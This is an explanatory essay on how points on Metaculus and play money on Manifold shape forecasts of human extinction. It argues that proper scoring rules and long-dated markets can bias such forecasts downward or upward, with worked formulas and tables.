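# Reputation and play-money incentives on forecasting questions about extinction

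## How forecasting sites reward accuracy without paying cash

Forecasting sites let members of the public assign probabilities to future events and later gain or lose something depending on what happens. Two of the best known are Metaculus, which rewards accuracy with points and rankings, and Manifold, which runs markets in a play currency called mana. Most of their questions concern topics such as politics, technology and economics, but both sites also have extinction questions, which resolve yes only if no humans are alive on a stated date. The forecasters' incentives partly determine how much weight their answers deserve.

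### A question that stays open until 2100

The Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) opened to the site's users on 12 November 2017. About 1,700 people had entered a forecast by November 2025. The question closes to new forecasts on 2 January 2100, and Metaculus has scheduled its resolution, the official decision on the answer, for the same day.

NunoSempere (2021), in *Fixed typos*, a revision to a public collection of forecasts, quoted the question's full text. The question is whether there will be "zero living humans on planet earth on January 1, 2100". Here, a human is a biological creature who descends from the humans of about the year 2000 through an unbroken chain of live births, or who could have viable offspring with them. Artificial intelligences, "ems" (minds emulated on a computer) and engineered species raised in artificial wombs do not count.

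That definition allows for unusual cases in which humans are extinct but someone is still around to be rewarded. Manifold hosts a similar market on extinction before 2030, which borrows its definition of a human from Metaculus. One commenter pointed out that if every human became an upload, the market would resolve yes and the people who had bet on extinction could still collect their mana, provided Manifold still existed. The words "planet earth" leave open whether humans elsewhere count, but under the borrowed text, a single living human anywhere in the observable universe is enough for a no if Metaculus's operators know of them.

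The background to the 2100 question cites an informal poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, which gave a median probability of 19% for human extinction by 2100. The author warns against relying on that number, because such conferences attract people who think extinction is likely. The author also concedes that Metaculus points "won't be very valuable anymore" after an extinction, and that checking for the last human would be practically impossible, but still asks people "to predict in good faith". An ordinary question should not need this request, because the scoring should make predicting in good faith the best strategy.

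A visitor to the page sees the title, the resolution criteria, the comments, a histogram and the community prediction, which is Metaculus's aggregate of its users' current forecasts (1% in November 2025). The aggregate is a time-weighted median, so a few extreme forecasts barely move it. To take part, the visitor enters a single probability, which stands until they change it.

### Proper scoring rules

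A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. A simple rule that gives forecasters the probability they placed on what happened can reward them for misreporting their beliefs. Under this rule, an 80% forecast earns 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it does not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with a forecaster who knows that a fair die has a one in six chance, or about 17%, of landing on six. Entering 17% earns 0.83 on the five rolls that are not a six and 0.17 on the one that is, for an average of 0.72. Entering 5% earns 0.95 five times and 0.05 once, for an average of 0.80. The forecaster does better by understating the chance, and would do best by entering zero.

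A proper scoring rule removes that temptation because forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their true belief. All of Metaculus's scores are based on the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero if that probability was 100%, negative if it was lower, and minus infinity if it was zero. On the die, the log score averages −0.54 for an entry of 5%, about −0.5 for 30%, and −0.45 for the honest 17%.

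The general proof is short. Someone who believes an event has probability *q* and enters *p* expects a log score of

*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

The slope of this expression as *p* changes is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). It is positive when *p* is below *q*, negative when *p* is above *q*, and zero only when they are equal. So the forecaster gains by moving *p* towards *q* from either side. The proof relies on the assumption that the forecaster values a point equally in both outcomes.

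The log score is lopsided near the ends of the scale. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.009 to the score if the forecaster is right and subtracts 2.3 if they are wrong. When Metaculus explained its redesign of the scores in late 2023, it said it preferred the log score to the Brier score, a proper rule based on squared error, because the log score is more sensitive below 10% and above 90%. One of the site's main goals was to forecast consequential events in those tails, and extinction is among the most consequential of these events.

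### Baseline and Peer scores

Raw log scores are never positive on a yes/no question, which users found confusing, so Metaculus publishes two rescaled versions. An April 2024 version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formulas. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a fixed chance forecast, which for a yes/no question is 50%:

Baseline score = 100 × (ln *P* − ln 0.5) / ln 2,

where *P* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Entering 50% scores zero and a perfect forecast scores 100. Someone who enters 80% gets about +68 if the answer is yes and −132 if it is no. If 80% is also what they believe, they expect 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about +28. Inflating the entry to 90% would bring +85 or −232 and cut the expected score to about +21. At 99% the expected score is −34.

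Metaculus accepts only entries from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes/no questions, which keeps Baseline scores between −897 and +99.9. The lower limit also prevents forecasters on extinction questions from reporting a risk below 0.1%, even if they believe it is lower.

The table below uses the same formula to show the stakes on the 2100 question. The last column is for a forecaster who believes the risk is 5%. The figures are scores at a single moment, before Metaculus averages them over the question's lifetime.

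| Probability of extinction entered | Score if humans survive | Score if humans are extinct | Expected score, believing 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +99.9 | −897 | +50 |
| 1% | +98.6 | −564 | +65 |
| 5% | +92.6 | −332 | +71 |
| 10% | +84.8 | −232 | +69 |
| 20% | +67.8 | −132 | +58 |

The honest forecast has the highest expected score, as it should under a proper scoring rule. But nearly all the incentive not to answer too low comes from the third column. Cutting the entry from 5% to 1% gains 6 points if humans survive and loses 232 if they do not. The survival scores are also high by the site's standards, since the median Baseline score on yes/no questions that had resolved by November 2023 was +17.

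The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of the other forecasters on the same question. Suppose three people enter 1%, 5% and 10% on the 2100 question. If humans survive, their Peer scores are about +6.8, +0.6 and −7.5. If humans are extinct, the scores are about −196, +46 and +150. Either way, the scores add up to zero, apart from rounding, because every point one forecaster gains comes from the others. Limits on the probabilities forecasters can enter cap Peer scores on yes/no questions at 691 in either direction.

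The community prediction on Metaculus usually gets a positive Peer score when scored as a forecaster, because a median of many forecasts is less noisy than most of the individual forecasts. Someone with no view of their own can therefore do fairly well by copying it. To discourage this, Metaculus hides the community prediction at the start of many questions, by default for two or three days.

### What points buy

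A good forecasting record on Metaculus earns rank rather than money, and the site displays rank through leaderboards and medals. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the top 1% of forecasters on a leaderboard receive gold, the next 1% silver and the next 3% bronze. One accuracy leaderboard adds up Baseline scores, which favours people who forecast on many questions. Another averages Peer scores, and Metaculus pads the record of anyone with less than about 30 questions' worth of forecasts so that a single lucky guess rarely wins a medal.

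When Metaculus announced its medal system, it awarded medals retroactively, going back to the site's founding. It put them on public profiles, where anyone who clicks a username can see how that person earned each one. The company hoped outsiders would value the medals too, and that forecasters might even list them on a resume.

For its accuracy medals, Metaculus assigns each question to a period long enough to contain its scheduled closing date, so more than seventy years will pass before a forecast on the 2100 question can count towards one. Metaculus also awards annual medals for comments, based on their upvotes, and for writing questions, based on how many people forecast on them each year. Neither depends on the answer or on the quality of the forecasts, so a user can earn standing now from a well-liked comment about extinction or a popular question about it.

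Some Metaculus tournaments do offer money. The fall 2026 Metaculus Cup (28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027) has a $5,000 prize pool, and Metaculus will add $2,500 if the community prediction beats a guest forecaster. Under the site's current tournament rules, a forecaster's share is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, and a negative total earns nothing. Squaring distorts the incentives slightly. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, a weaker claim than it makes for the scores themselves.

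### Prices in play money

Manifold's users trade in a play currency called mana, and the market price serves as the forecast, so they have no scoring formula to learn. Each new user gets 1,000 mana (M1,000) and can buy more, but mana cannot be turned back into cash. Anyone can create a market on almost anything, and the creator normally decides how it resolves. In November 2026, the page for Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, a market on the value of an AI company, still advertised play money and M1,000 to start.

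In a yes/no market on Manifold, traders buy YES or NO shares. Each share pays M1 if it is correct and nothing otherwise. A YES share that costs M0.75 is worth buying only for a trader who thinks the chance of yes is above 75%, so the site displays the price as a probability. A NO share costs the rest of the M1, here M0.25.

Manifold's own example is a market on whether the Democrats would win the 2024 US presidential election. Suppose the price was 50% and a trader thought the true chance was 60%. Ignoring the price increase caused by the purchase itself, M100 would buy 200 YES shares at M0.50 each. A Democratic win would pay M200, a profit of M100, and a defeat would pay nothing. The expected payout by the trader's estimate is 0.6 × 200 = M120, so the expected profit is M20, or M0.10 a share. The Democrats lost, so the shares would have paid nothing.

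The example understates the importance of the rise in price, which is how traders' beliefs change the displayed probability. Manifold fills each order first from other traders' standing offers and then from an automated market maker, a program that is always available to trade and raises the price of whichever shares people buy. The trader who believes the probability is 60% has a reason to keep buying until the price reaches 60%, but not beyond. Someone who believes it is 55% then has a reason to push the price back down. Traders can also sell before the question resolves. If the price had risen to 58% during the campaign, the trader could have sold the 200 shares for about M116, a profit of about M16, regardless of how people later voted.

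Manifold says its traders put effort into earning a currency that buys nothing outside the site because they compete for prestige and for the sense of progress that comes from trading well. It cites its public calibration record, sports betting, and internal markets at firms such as Google as evidence that play money can produce good forecasts. This argument is reasonable for elections and product launches. However, all of the evidence necessarily comes from questions whose winners were alive to enjoy winning, which would not be true of anyone who correctly predicted human extinction.

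Kalshi and Polymarket, two large exchanges where people bet cash on events, appear to list no direct market on human extinction. No one who correctly predicts extinction will be alive to receive a reward, whether it is cash, points or play money such as mana.

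## Why a scoring rule rewards low answers when extinction means no score

The proof that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty assumes that forecasters value a point equally whatever happens. On an extinction question, they may care less about points awarded after humans are extinct. If so, their best answer is lower than the probability they believe.

### The best report for a given weight

Let *p* be the probability of extinction that a forecaster believes, and *r* the probability they report. The weight *w* is how much they value, when forecasting, a point due in the case of extinction relative to a point due in the case of survival. At a weight of 1 they value the two equally, and at 0 a point due after extinction is worth nothing to them. Under the log score, this forecaster wants the *r* that maximises

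*p* · *w* · ln *r* + (1 − *p*) · ln(1 − *r*).

As in the unweighted case, the best *r* is where the slope is zero. Here the slope is *pw*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), so the best report satisfies

*r*/(1 − *r*) = *w* · *p*/(1 − *p*).

Each side contains a probability divided by one minus that probability, which is the odds. So the odds of the best report equal *w* times the odds the forecaster believes. If *w* is 1, the best report is the probability the forecaster believes.

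A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% puts the odds at 1 to 9. If *w* is 0.5, the best report has odds of 1 to 18, or a probability of 5.3%. If *w* is 0.1, the best report has odds of 1 to 90, or a probability of 1.1%. If *w* is 0, a lower *r* is always better, so the best report is Metaculus's minimum of 0.1%.

The Baseline and Peer scores lead to the same answers. Both multiply the log score by a constant and add or subtract a term that does not depend on the forecaster's own entry, so the best *r* stays the same. The Brier score does too. Its expected penalty, with the weight included, is *pw*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which is smallest when *pw*(1 − *r*) = (1 − *p*)*r*, the same condition on the odds.

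Every proper scoring rule has this property. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the general theorem and credits it to a 2011 paper by Gneiting and Ranjan. If a proper score is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report is the forecaster's belief multiplied by that weight and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With two outcomes, the forecaster's expected score is *pw* times the extinction score plus 1 − *p* times the survival score. Dividing *pw* and 1 − *p* by their sum turns them into probabilities, *pw*/(*pw* + 1 − *p*) for extinction and the rest for survival. The forecaster therefore has the same incentives as someone who believes these probabilities and values all points equally, and a proper rule gives that person a reason to report them.

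The table shows the best report for several beliefs and weights, with anything below 0.1% raised to the site's minimum.

| Probability believed | *w* = 1 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0.01 | *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% | 8.3% | 0.1% |

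For small risks, the best report is roughly the belief multiplied by *w*, so a reader needs to know *w* to infer the belief from a published forecast. If all forecasters on a question had the same weight and reported accordingly, a median report of 1% would reflect a median belief of about 2% for *w* = 0.5, 9% for *w* = 0.1, and 50% for *w* = 0.01. If weights differ between people, a higher forecast may not even indicate a higher belief. Someone who believes the risk is 10% and has a weight of 0.1 will report a lower number than someone who believes it is 2% and has a weight of 1.

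A site that knew how much weight its users gave to points awarded after extinction could correct for it by offering more of those points, for example ten times as many for a weight of 0.1. But no multiplier works for a weight of zero. The expected value of a report is then (1 − *p*) times the score it earns on survival. The belief *p* scales this value equally for all reports, so it doesn't affect which report is best. This is true of any formula for the survival score, so no scoring rule that awards points only after the outcome can give a user who gives no weight to points after extinction a reason to reveal *p*.

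The same problem arises when a catastrophe would kill most people but not everyone. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021) collects Metaculus forecasts of "near extinction", a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years and at least 95% within 25. Suppose a forecaster wants points only if alive to enjoy them, and expects to be no more likely to survive than anyone else. Then *w* is at most 0.05, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% will report at most 0.6%. The series also covers catastrophes that kill as little as 10% of the population. For one of that size, *w* is 0.9 and the same belief leads to a report of 9.1%, only slightly too low, assuming Metaculus survives and its users still want points.

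### When only survivors check the forecasts

Lerch and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which people check forecasts only after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, the economists who had predicted it got much attention. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 numbers and compared two forecasters. One knew the average of the distribution each number would be drawn from, and forecast that average. The other, an "extremist", always forecast 2.5 higher. Across all the numbers, the informed forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Across the highest 5%, the errors were 1.35 and 1.16, so the extremist looked better.

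A selection effect favours low forecasts on extinction questions, because people can check the record only if humans have survived. Someone who enters 0.1% on every extinction question will therefore have an excellent record whenever anyone checks it, even if the true risk was much higher.

Weighted scoring rules that emphasize some outcomes and remain proper do not solve the problem when extinction means no score. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) describes them as a common way around the forecaster's dilemma. Lerch and colleagues give formulas for two weighted versions of the log score. If survival gets full weight and extinction none, the conditional likelihood score is zero for every forecast, so it is proper only because it gives forecasters no reason to enter any particular number. With the same weights, the censored likelihood score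 becomes the ordinary log score, including the penalty for extinction, which could never be applied.

### How many points a low answer is worth

How tempting it is to enter a low answer depends on what the forecaster believes. The second column below gives the extra Baseline points a forecaster would earn, if humans survived, by entering 0.1% instead of their actual belief. The third column multiplies this gain by the forecaster's own probability of survival to get the expected gain for someone with a weight of zero.

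| Probability believed | Extra points on survival | Expected gain if *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 15.1 | 13.6 |
| 20% | 32.0 | 25.6 |
| 50% | 99.9 | 49.9 |
| 90% | 332 | 33 |

A person who thinks extinction is very unlikely gains almost nothing by reporting a lower probability. At a belief of 10%, the gain if the question is scored is close to the median Baseline score of +17, and at 50% it is about 100 points. So the incentive is strongest for the people whose honest answers would raise the aggregate most. The expected gain peaks at about 53 points for a belief of 63%, then falls because someone nearly certain of extinction hardly expects to receive a score. Few forecasters are likely to be that pessimistic.

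A forecaster who believes 10% but enters the minimum of 0.1% loses 53 points in expectation if they give points due in extinction a weight of 1, and gains 13.6 if they give them a weight of zero. The two answers break even at a weight of about 0.2. Below that weight, the forecaster would do better entering 0.1% than their true belief, and would usually do better still with an answer between the two.

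Some people who would refuse to enter a false forecast might not forecast at all. Metaculus counts a forecaster's score as zero for any time before their first forecast. Suppose everyone else on an extinction question forecasts 1%, and a newcomer believes 10%. An honest forecast gets a Peer score of −9.5 if humans survive and +230 if they do not. If the newcomer gives the extinction score a weight of 1, the expected score is about +14. If the weight is below about 0.37, the expected score is negative, so not forecasting is better than forecasting honestly. These abstentions would lower the community prediction without anyone misreporting a belief.

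These gains also assume that the forecast stands for the question's whole lifetime. The 2100 question will be open for about 30,000 days, and Metaculus averages the score over all of them. If humanity survives, a forecaster who enters 10% instead of 0.1% for one year loses less than 0.2 points, so forecasting honestly until next December would not lower anyone's score much.

### The "lowest possible probability" comment

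A Metaculus user commented on an extinction question that the best strategy was to "assign the lowest possible probability", since this would earn the most points if humanity survived, and nobody would be interested in the outcome if it did not. The user described the comment as "pseudo humorous".

Linch, a commenter on Tamay's post, quoted the joke on 16 February 2021 as a reason for caution. Linch thought Metaculus's long-term predictions had a number of biases, possibly more than its short-term ones. Linch believed that some forecasters, without estimating how many, took comments like this one seriously or were flippant about long-term questions for other reasons, and that readers should therefore rely more on other sources. Linch also raised the counterargument that Metaculus is unusually public and quantitative, so its errors are easy to see, while other sources may have larger errors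 that nobody can see. Linch took this seriously but did not find it overwhelming.

The joke is a valid argument if the forecaster wants points, cares about them only if humans survive, will be there to receive them, and has no stronger reason to answer differently. On a question that closes in 2100, the weakest premise is that the forecaster will be there. Another commenter, Pablo, replied to Linch the next day that by 2100 the user would almost certainly be dead, Metaculus would be gone, or the user would no longer value the points. Even the slightest concern for accuracy should therefore outweigh the expected benefit of a low answer. Pablo conceded that some people might take great pleasure in being able to say, 80 years later, that they had predicted humanity's survival.

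When a third commenter thought "virtually certain" was a bit strong, Pablo put numbers on the claim: a 6% chance that Metaculus would exist in 2100, a 1% chance that a user would be alive then, and perhaps a 15% chance that the user would care if both were true. The product is about one in 10,000. Pablo based the 1% on a glance at life tables and the 6% on "anthropic reasoning", which here probably means inferring how long the site would last from how long it had lasted already. Under one such rule, something that has existed for *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting another *t* years. Metaculus was a little over five years old and 2100 was 79 years away, which gives about 6%.

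Linch replied that users were somewhat more likely to be alive than that, because of "big correlated stuff", presumably meaning developments that could lengthen many people's lives. This is a fair objection to the 1%, but even a 10% chance of being alive would raise the combined figure to only about one in 1,000, which is still too low for the joke to work. On Pablo's estimate, the 15 points that tempt a person who puts extinction at 10% have an expected value of 0.0015 points.

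However, Pablo's reply does not show that *w* is close to 1. The weight is a ratio, and even a tiny reward on survival is infinitely larger than none. Someone whose only motive was points would enter 0.1% even if they had only a one in 10,000 chance of collecting them. The reply works only if the forecaster has some other reason to be accurate, however weak.

A simple extension of the formula shows how weak it can be. Let *s* be the value to the forecaster of a point due on survival, counting only the chance of being there to enjoy it. Let *k* be the value they place on the same point simply as a measure of accuracy, whatever happens to humanity. A point due on survival is then worth *s* + *k* and a point due in extinction is worth *k*, so

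*w* = *k*/(*s* + *k*).

Suppose *k* is 0.01, so the forecaster cares a hundred times more about collecting a point than about deserving it. On the 2100 question, with Pablo's one in 10,000 as *s*, the weight is 0.99, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% reports 9.9%. On a question that resolves next year, *s* is close to 1 and the weight falls to about 0.01, so the same forecaster with the same belief would report 0.1%.

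Pablo conceded that the joke may have some force for shorter horizons, and also worried that discussing the strategy would erode the norm of honest forecasting. But most people think extinction by a near date is very unlikely, so they have few points to gain by reporting an even lower probability. Going from 1% to 0.1% earns 1.3 points, which may be too little to motivate anyone, although it makes the reported risk ten times smaller. The incentive is more worrying when someone assigns a high probability to extinction by a near date. Someone who put 20% on extinction within five years would have 32 points to gain and a good chance of being alive to receive them if humans survived.

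The forecasts are evidence against the premise that everyone wants only points. If all forecasters on the 2100 question wanted only points and had a weight of zero, every entry would be 0.1%. In January 2025 the community prediction on jzima's question was 1%, with a displayed range of 0.1% to 8%, so many people were evidently not following the joke's advice. The lower end of the range is harder to interpret, because someone who follows the advice and someone who honestly believes the risk is 0.1% or less both enter the same number.

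### Whether the weight must be zero

On an extinction question, *w* can be above zero even though the forecaster would not be alive to enjoy the points, because they choose their report while alive and can care now about what happens after they die. People write wills and buy life insurance for this reason. Those examples involve someone who benefits later, and extinction leaves no such person, but a forecaster can also want their beliefs to match the world, including a world they will not see. If the risk really is 10%, a report of 0.1% is already a bad forecast when they enter it.

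A forecaster who thinks people will use the community prediction to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction also has a reason to report honestly, even if no one checks the answer in 2100. But the same belief could lead the forecaster to exaggerate if they want more spending than an honest number would justify.

Weights above zero are therefore reasonable, and a person who cared only about having been right would have a weight of 1. But this weight comes from the forecaster rather than the scoring rule. Metaculus assures forecasters that they will maximise their expected score by predicting what they believe, but that is not enough to make honesty in their interest if their weight is low.

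### Separating beliefs from values

Economists use the term *state-dependent utility* when the value of a reward to someone depends on what else has happened, as well as on the reward's size. This makes it harder in general to learn people's beliefs by offering them rewards. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, a 1988 article by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler (reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), discusses a closely related problem, in which an expert already has something at stake in the event.

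For example, suppose a flood would destroy half of a homeowner's wealth, and the value they place on an extra dollar is inversely proportional to their wealth. A dollar is then worth twice as much to them after a flood as without one, which corresponds to a weight of 2. If they believe the risk is 10% and a proper scoring rule pays them small sums of money, their best report is about 18%. The higher report acts as a little extra insurance, because it pays them more if the flood happens, when they will need the money more.

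Kadane and colleagues compare scoring rules with lotteries and promissory notes. In a lottery, the expert chooses between a prize that depends on the event and the same prize with a known probability. A promissory note pays a fixed sum if the event occurs, much like a YES share on Manifold. All three procedures produce honest answers if each extra dollar is worth the same to the expert however many they have. If the value of an extra dollar varies with how many they have, lotteries still produce honest answers as long as the expert has no other stake in the event. Scoring rules and notes can then distort the answer even without such a stake, although the distortion disappears as the payments shrink towards zero. If the expert also has a stake in the event, they may give a false answer under any of the three.

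These remedies do not apply to a forecaster with a weight of zero, who might value the hundredth point as much as the first while humans survive and still place no value on any point after extinction. Smaller rewards do not help by themselves, because halving every score halves both sides of the comparison and does not change *w*. They help only if the forecaster also has some other motive for accuracy, as in Pablo's reply.

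Offering a choice between lotteries doesn't reveal a forecaster's estimate of the risk either. One lottery might pay a prize if humans survive to 2100, and the other the same prize if a coin lands heads, with both paid after that date. Neither is worth anything to the forecaster if humans go extinct. If humans survive, the first prize is certain and the second has a 50% chance of being paid, so the forecaster prefers the first whether they think the risk is 1% or 99%. Paying the coin's prize immediately would make the choice depend on their estimate of the risk, but also on how much they prefer rewards now to rewards later.

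A person's choices between bets may not reveal what they believe, even to an observer who sees every choice. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage defined subjective probability in terms of the choices a person makes. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argued that these definitions rely on an unstated convention that the value of a reward does not depend on the event. The axioms of the theory do not imply this convention, so the probabilities that fit someone's choices need not be the ones they believe. On an extinction question, for example, a person who believes 10% and has a weight of 0.1 will make exactly the same choices between bets in points as a person who believes 1.1% and has a weight of 1.

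Edi Karni and Zvi Safra had expressed this pessimism in the title of an earlier paper, *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1995). Karni's later work was more hopeful. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) describes two kinds of procedure for cases where the experimenter cannot see what a person already stands to gain or lose. One relies on utility having a limit, presumably because a large enough prize brings anyone close to that limit whatever they started with. The other infers the person's existing stakes from their choices, then asks for probabilities. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) presents an experimental design for people whose values change with the event.

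So elicitation is possible in some cases where a simple scoring rule fails. But if a forecaster places no value on any prize after extinction, a larger prize will not bring them closer to a limit, and they will be indifferent between all bets that pay only if extinction occurs. A laboratory experimenter can usually avoid this problem by asking about an event in which the subjects have no other stake, but someone writing an extinction question cannot.

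## What play money is worth to someone betting on extinction

On Manifold, people answer an extinction question by buying shares, and which side they buy depends on *w*, the weight they give to mana paid out after extinction. A trader who gives it little weight will bet against extinction even when the price is below their own estimate of the risk. This effect alone would push extinction markets close to zero, but they trade well above it, largely because betting on survival ties up mana for years for a very small return.

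### When a YES share is worth buying

Suppose a YES share on extinction costs *c*, and a trader believes the probability of extinction is *p*. If humans go extinct, the share pays M1 and the trader gains 1 − *c*, which they value at only *w* times the same gain on survival. If humans survive, they lose *c*. Leaving the wait aside for now, buying the share and holding it to resolution is worthwhile only if

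*pw*(1 − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*c*,

which rearranges to

*c*/(1 − *c*) < *w* · *p*/(1 − *p*).

YES is therefore the better buy only if the odds implied by the price are below *w* times the trader's own odds, and NO is better if they are above that. The price at which the trader switches sides is the probability they would report under a proper scoring rule.

If a market is at 5% (odds of 1 to 19), a trader who believes the probability is 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and has a weight of 1 buys YES and expects a profit of M0.05 a share. Buying YES stops being worthwhile at a weight of about 0.47. Below that, the trader buys NO and pushes the price down, even though they think extinction is twice as likely as the market price implies. With a weight of zero, the trader prefers NO at any price and would buy YES for profit only if they hoped to resell it before the market resolves.

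### Bets that extinction would cancel

Extinction can also affect the price of a market on something else, if it would prevent the market from paying. A trader with a weight of zero ignores every outcome in which humans are gone, so they price any event at its probability conditional on survival:

price = P(event and survival) / P(survival) = P(event) · P(survival given the event) / P(survival).

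Suppose a trader thinks a safety treaty has a 40% chance of being signed this decade. They put the risk of extinction before the market pays at 10%, or 5% if governments sign the treaty. They should pay up to 0.40 × 0.95/0.90, or 42.2%, for YES. If an event makes extinction more likely, YES is worth less than the event's probability. For a war that has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the risk to 30%, the trader values YES at 7.8%. YES on extinction itself is worth zero, because the probability of surviving it is zero.

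With a weight of 1, these prices equal the ordinary probabilities, and weights in between give prices in between. The effect is small in most markets because only extinction before the payment date counts. If the risk over the next year is 3%, even an event that removed it completely would be priced only about 3% above its ordinary price, so a 50% chance would be priced at 51.5%.

### The cost of waiting

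An extinction market's price reaches zero only if traders keep betting against extinction until it gets there. On Manifold, they do this by buying NO shares, which they pay for upfront. At a market price of 5%, a NO share costs M0.95 and pays M1 if humans survive. If the market runs for five years, M95 spent on NO shares becomes M100, a return of about 1% a year. One unit of mana, Manifold's play money, costs about a cent, so the M5 profit is worth about five cents. Manifold also pays users up to M25 a day for keeping up a streak of daily predictions, which is five times the profit from the five-year bet.

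A trader who could earn 5% a year in other markets would need a much higher extinction price to make selling worthwhile. Over four years, M82.3 would grow to M100 elsewhere, so they stop buying NO when it costs more than that, or when the extinction price falls to about 18%. In general, if a trader can earn a yearly return of *i* elsewhere and the market has *T* years to run, the lowest price at which they will sell is

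1 − 1/(1 + *i*)^*T*.

This formula applies to a trader who is certain of survival, or who has a weight of zero and so acts as if survival were certain.

| Years to run | Earning 1% a year elsewhere | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 31.7% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 38.6% | 61.4% |
| 35 | 29.4% | 81.9% | 96.4% |

Even 10% may be too low for the most active traders. In January 2026, a user called AnonUser reported making about M4,000 a month on a net worth of about M121,000, partly with borrowed mana. That is roughly 40% a year, and a trader who could sustain it would stop selling a four-year extinction market once the price fell to 74%. Good traders usually correct wrong prices, but they also give up the most profit when their mana is tied up in a long market.

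The wait discourages YES buyers too, but they have less at stake. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* points out that at a price of 2%, a NO holder needs about 50 times as much capital as a YES holder. Waiting therefore raises low prices and lowers high ones. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, an essay by a Manifold user called brod, gives the example of a market that put the chance of Jesus returning in 2026 at 3%. Few of its traders can have thought the chance was that high, but correcting the price would have earned them only about 3%.

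Low weights push extinction prices down, while the returns traders could earn elsewhere keep them up. These effects could cancel out, but only by coincidence. A trader who puts the probability of extinction at 10%, has a weight of 1 and can earn 5% a year elsewhere will buy YES on a four-year market only below 8.2% and NO only above 26%. Between those prices they have no reason to trade, so a price of 20% may go uncorrected even if everyone thinks the probability is 10%.

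The cost of waiting also makes prices fall over time, even if nobody's beliefs change. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* describes a Manifold market that gave a 30% chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030, and attributes the figure to the general problems of long-term markets. A trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would stop selling at 29% with seven years left, at 22% with five years left, and at 5% with one year left. Someone watching the price could mistake the decline for good news about AI.

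Waiting alone can't explain a high price, because it only stops people from selling. Someone must have bought YES, or the market must have started high. Those who bought YES either care somewhat about being right after extinction, hope to resell at a higher price, or are willing to lose a little mana to express an opinion.

### What mana can be used for

How much traders care about any of this depends on what they can do with mana. In Manifold's early days, critics usually objected that nobody had a reason to care about a fake currency. Manifold responded in 2022 by letting users donate their winnings to a charity of their choice, at a rate of M100 to the dollar.

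In 2024, Manifold moved towards cash prizes. In *Why pivot*, SG told users that Manifold was not working as a business and that real money could save it. But offering cash prizes meant treating mana as a liability, and SG thought the least bad way to manage that was to change the rate at which users could buy and redeem it. According to a comment on *Mana should go out of the system to avoid inflation*, the rate went from M100 to M1,000 per dollar and later back. People who had planned to donate therefore had a reason to do so before the first change.

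The new model used a second token called sweepcash. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) explained that most US states ban gambling and others require complicated licences, but companies could use a "sweepstakes loophole". Under Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, users could withdraw sweepcash winnings as money, with a $25 minimum, but could not turn mana into sweepcash. The scheme ended in March 2025. Manifold told its investors that fewer people had used sweepcash than it had hoped, that the second currency had made the site confusing, and that looser US regulation now favoured rivals such as Kalshi.

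Mana is now mainly useful for continuing to play on Manifold. According to Manifold's April 2026 FAQ, users can spend it to create, bet in and subsidise markets. A larger balance also allows bigger bets and shows other users how well someone has traded. Osieczanek wrote in *Manifold Markets Review* in November 2026 that users can still donate mana to approved charities, but the FAQ doesn't mention this. A Manifold market on the company's next change of direction lists "adding a major charity program" as an example of such a change, so any remaining donation scheme is probably small.

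Charity donations and cash prizes lower the weight *w* because they make winning more valuable only if humans survive. Real prizes also give users more reason not to tie up mana for years. A play currency that buys almost nothing therefore has an advantage on extinction questions, because its users may care relatively more about being right. The disadvantage is that they may not care much about the outcome of any trade.

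### Borrowing against a long bet

Manifold has tried to reduce the drawback of waiting for a market to resolve by lending traders back the mana they have bet. Under the old system, it made a daily interest-free loan of 1% of the stake still tied up, and deducted the total when the market resolved. After *T* days the loans covered 1 − 0.99^*T* of the stake: 6.8% after a week, 63% after 100 days and 97% after a year. A commenter on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026) recalled that the share lent each day had once been 4%, and later 1.5%.

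These loans could make a large difference on long markets. A trader who clicked the loan button every day would forgo roughly the same return as if their whole stake were locked up for 100 days, however far away the resolution date was. If total loans were unlimited, someone who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would sell a four-year extinction market down to about 1.6%, compared with 18% without loans.

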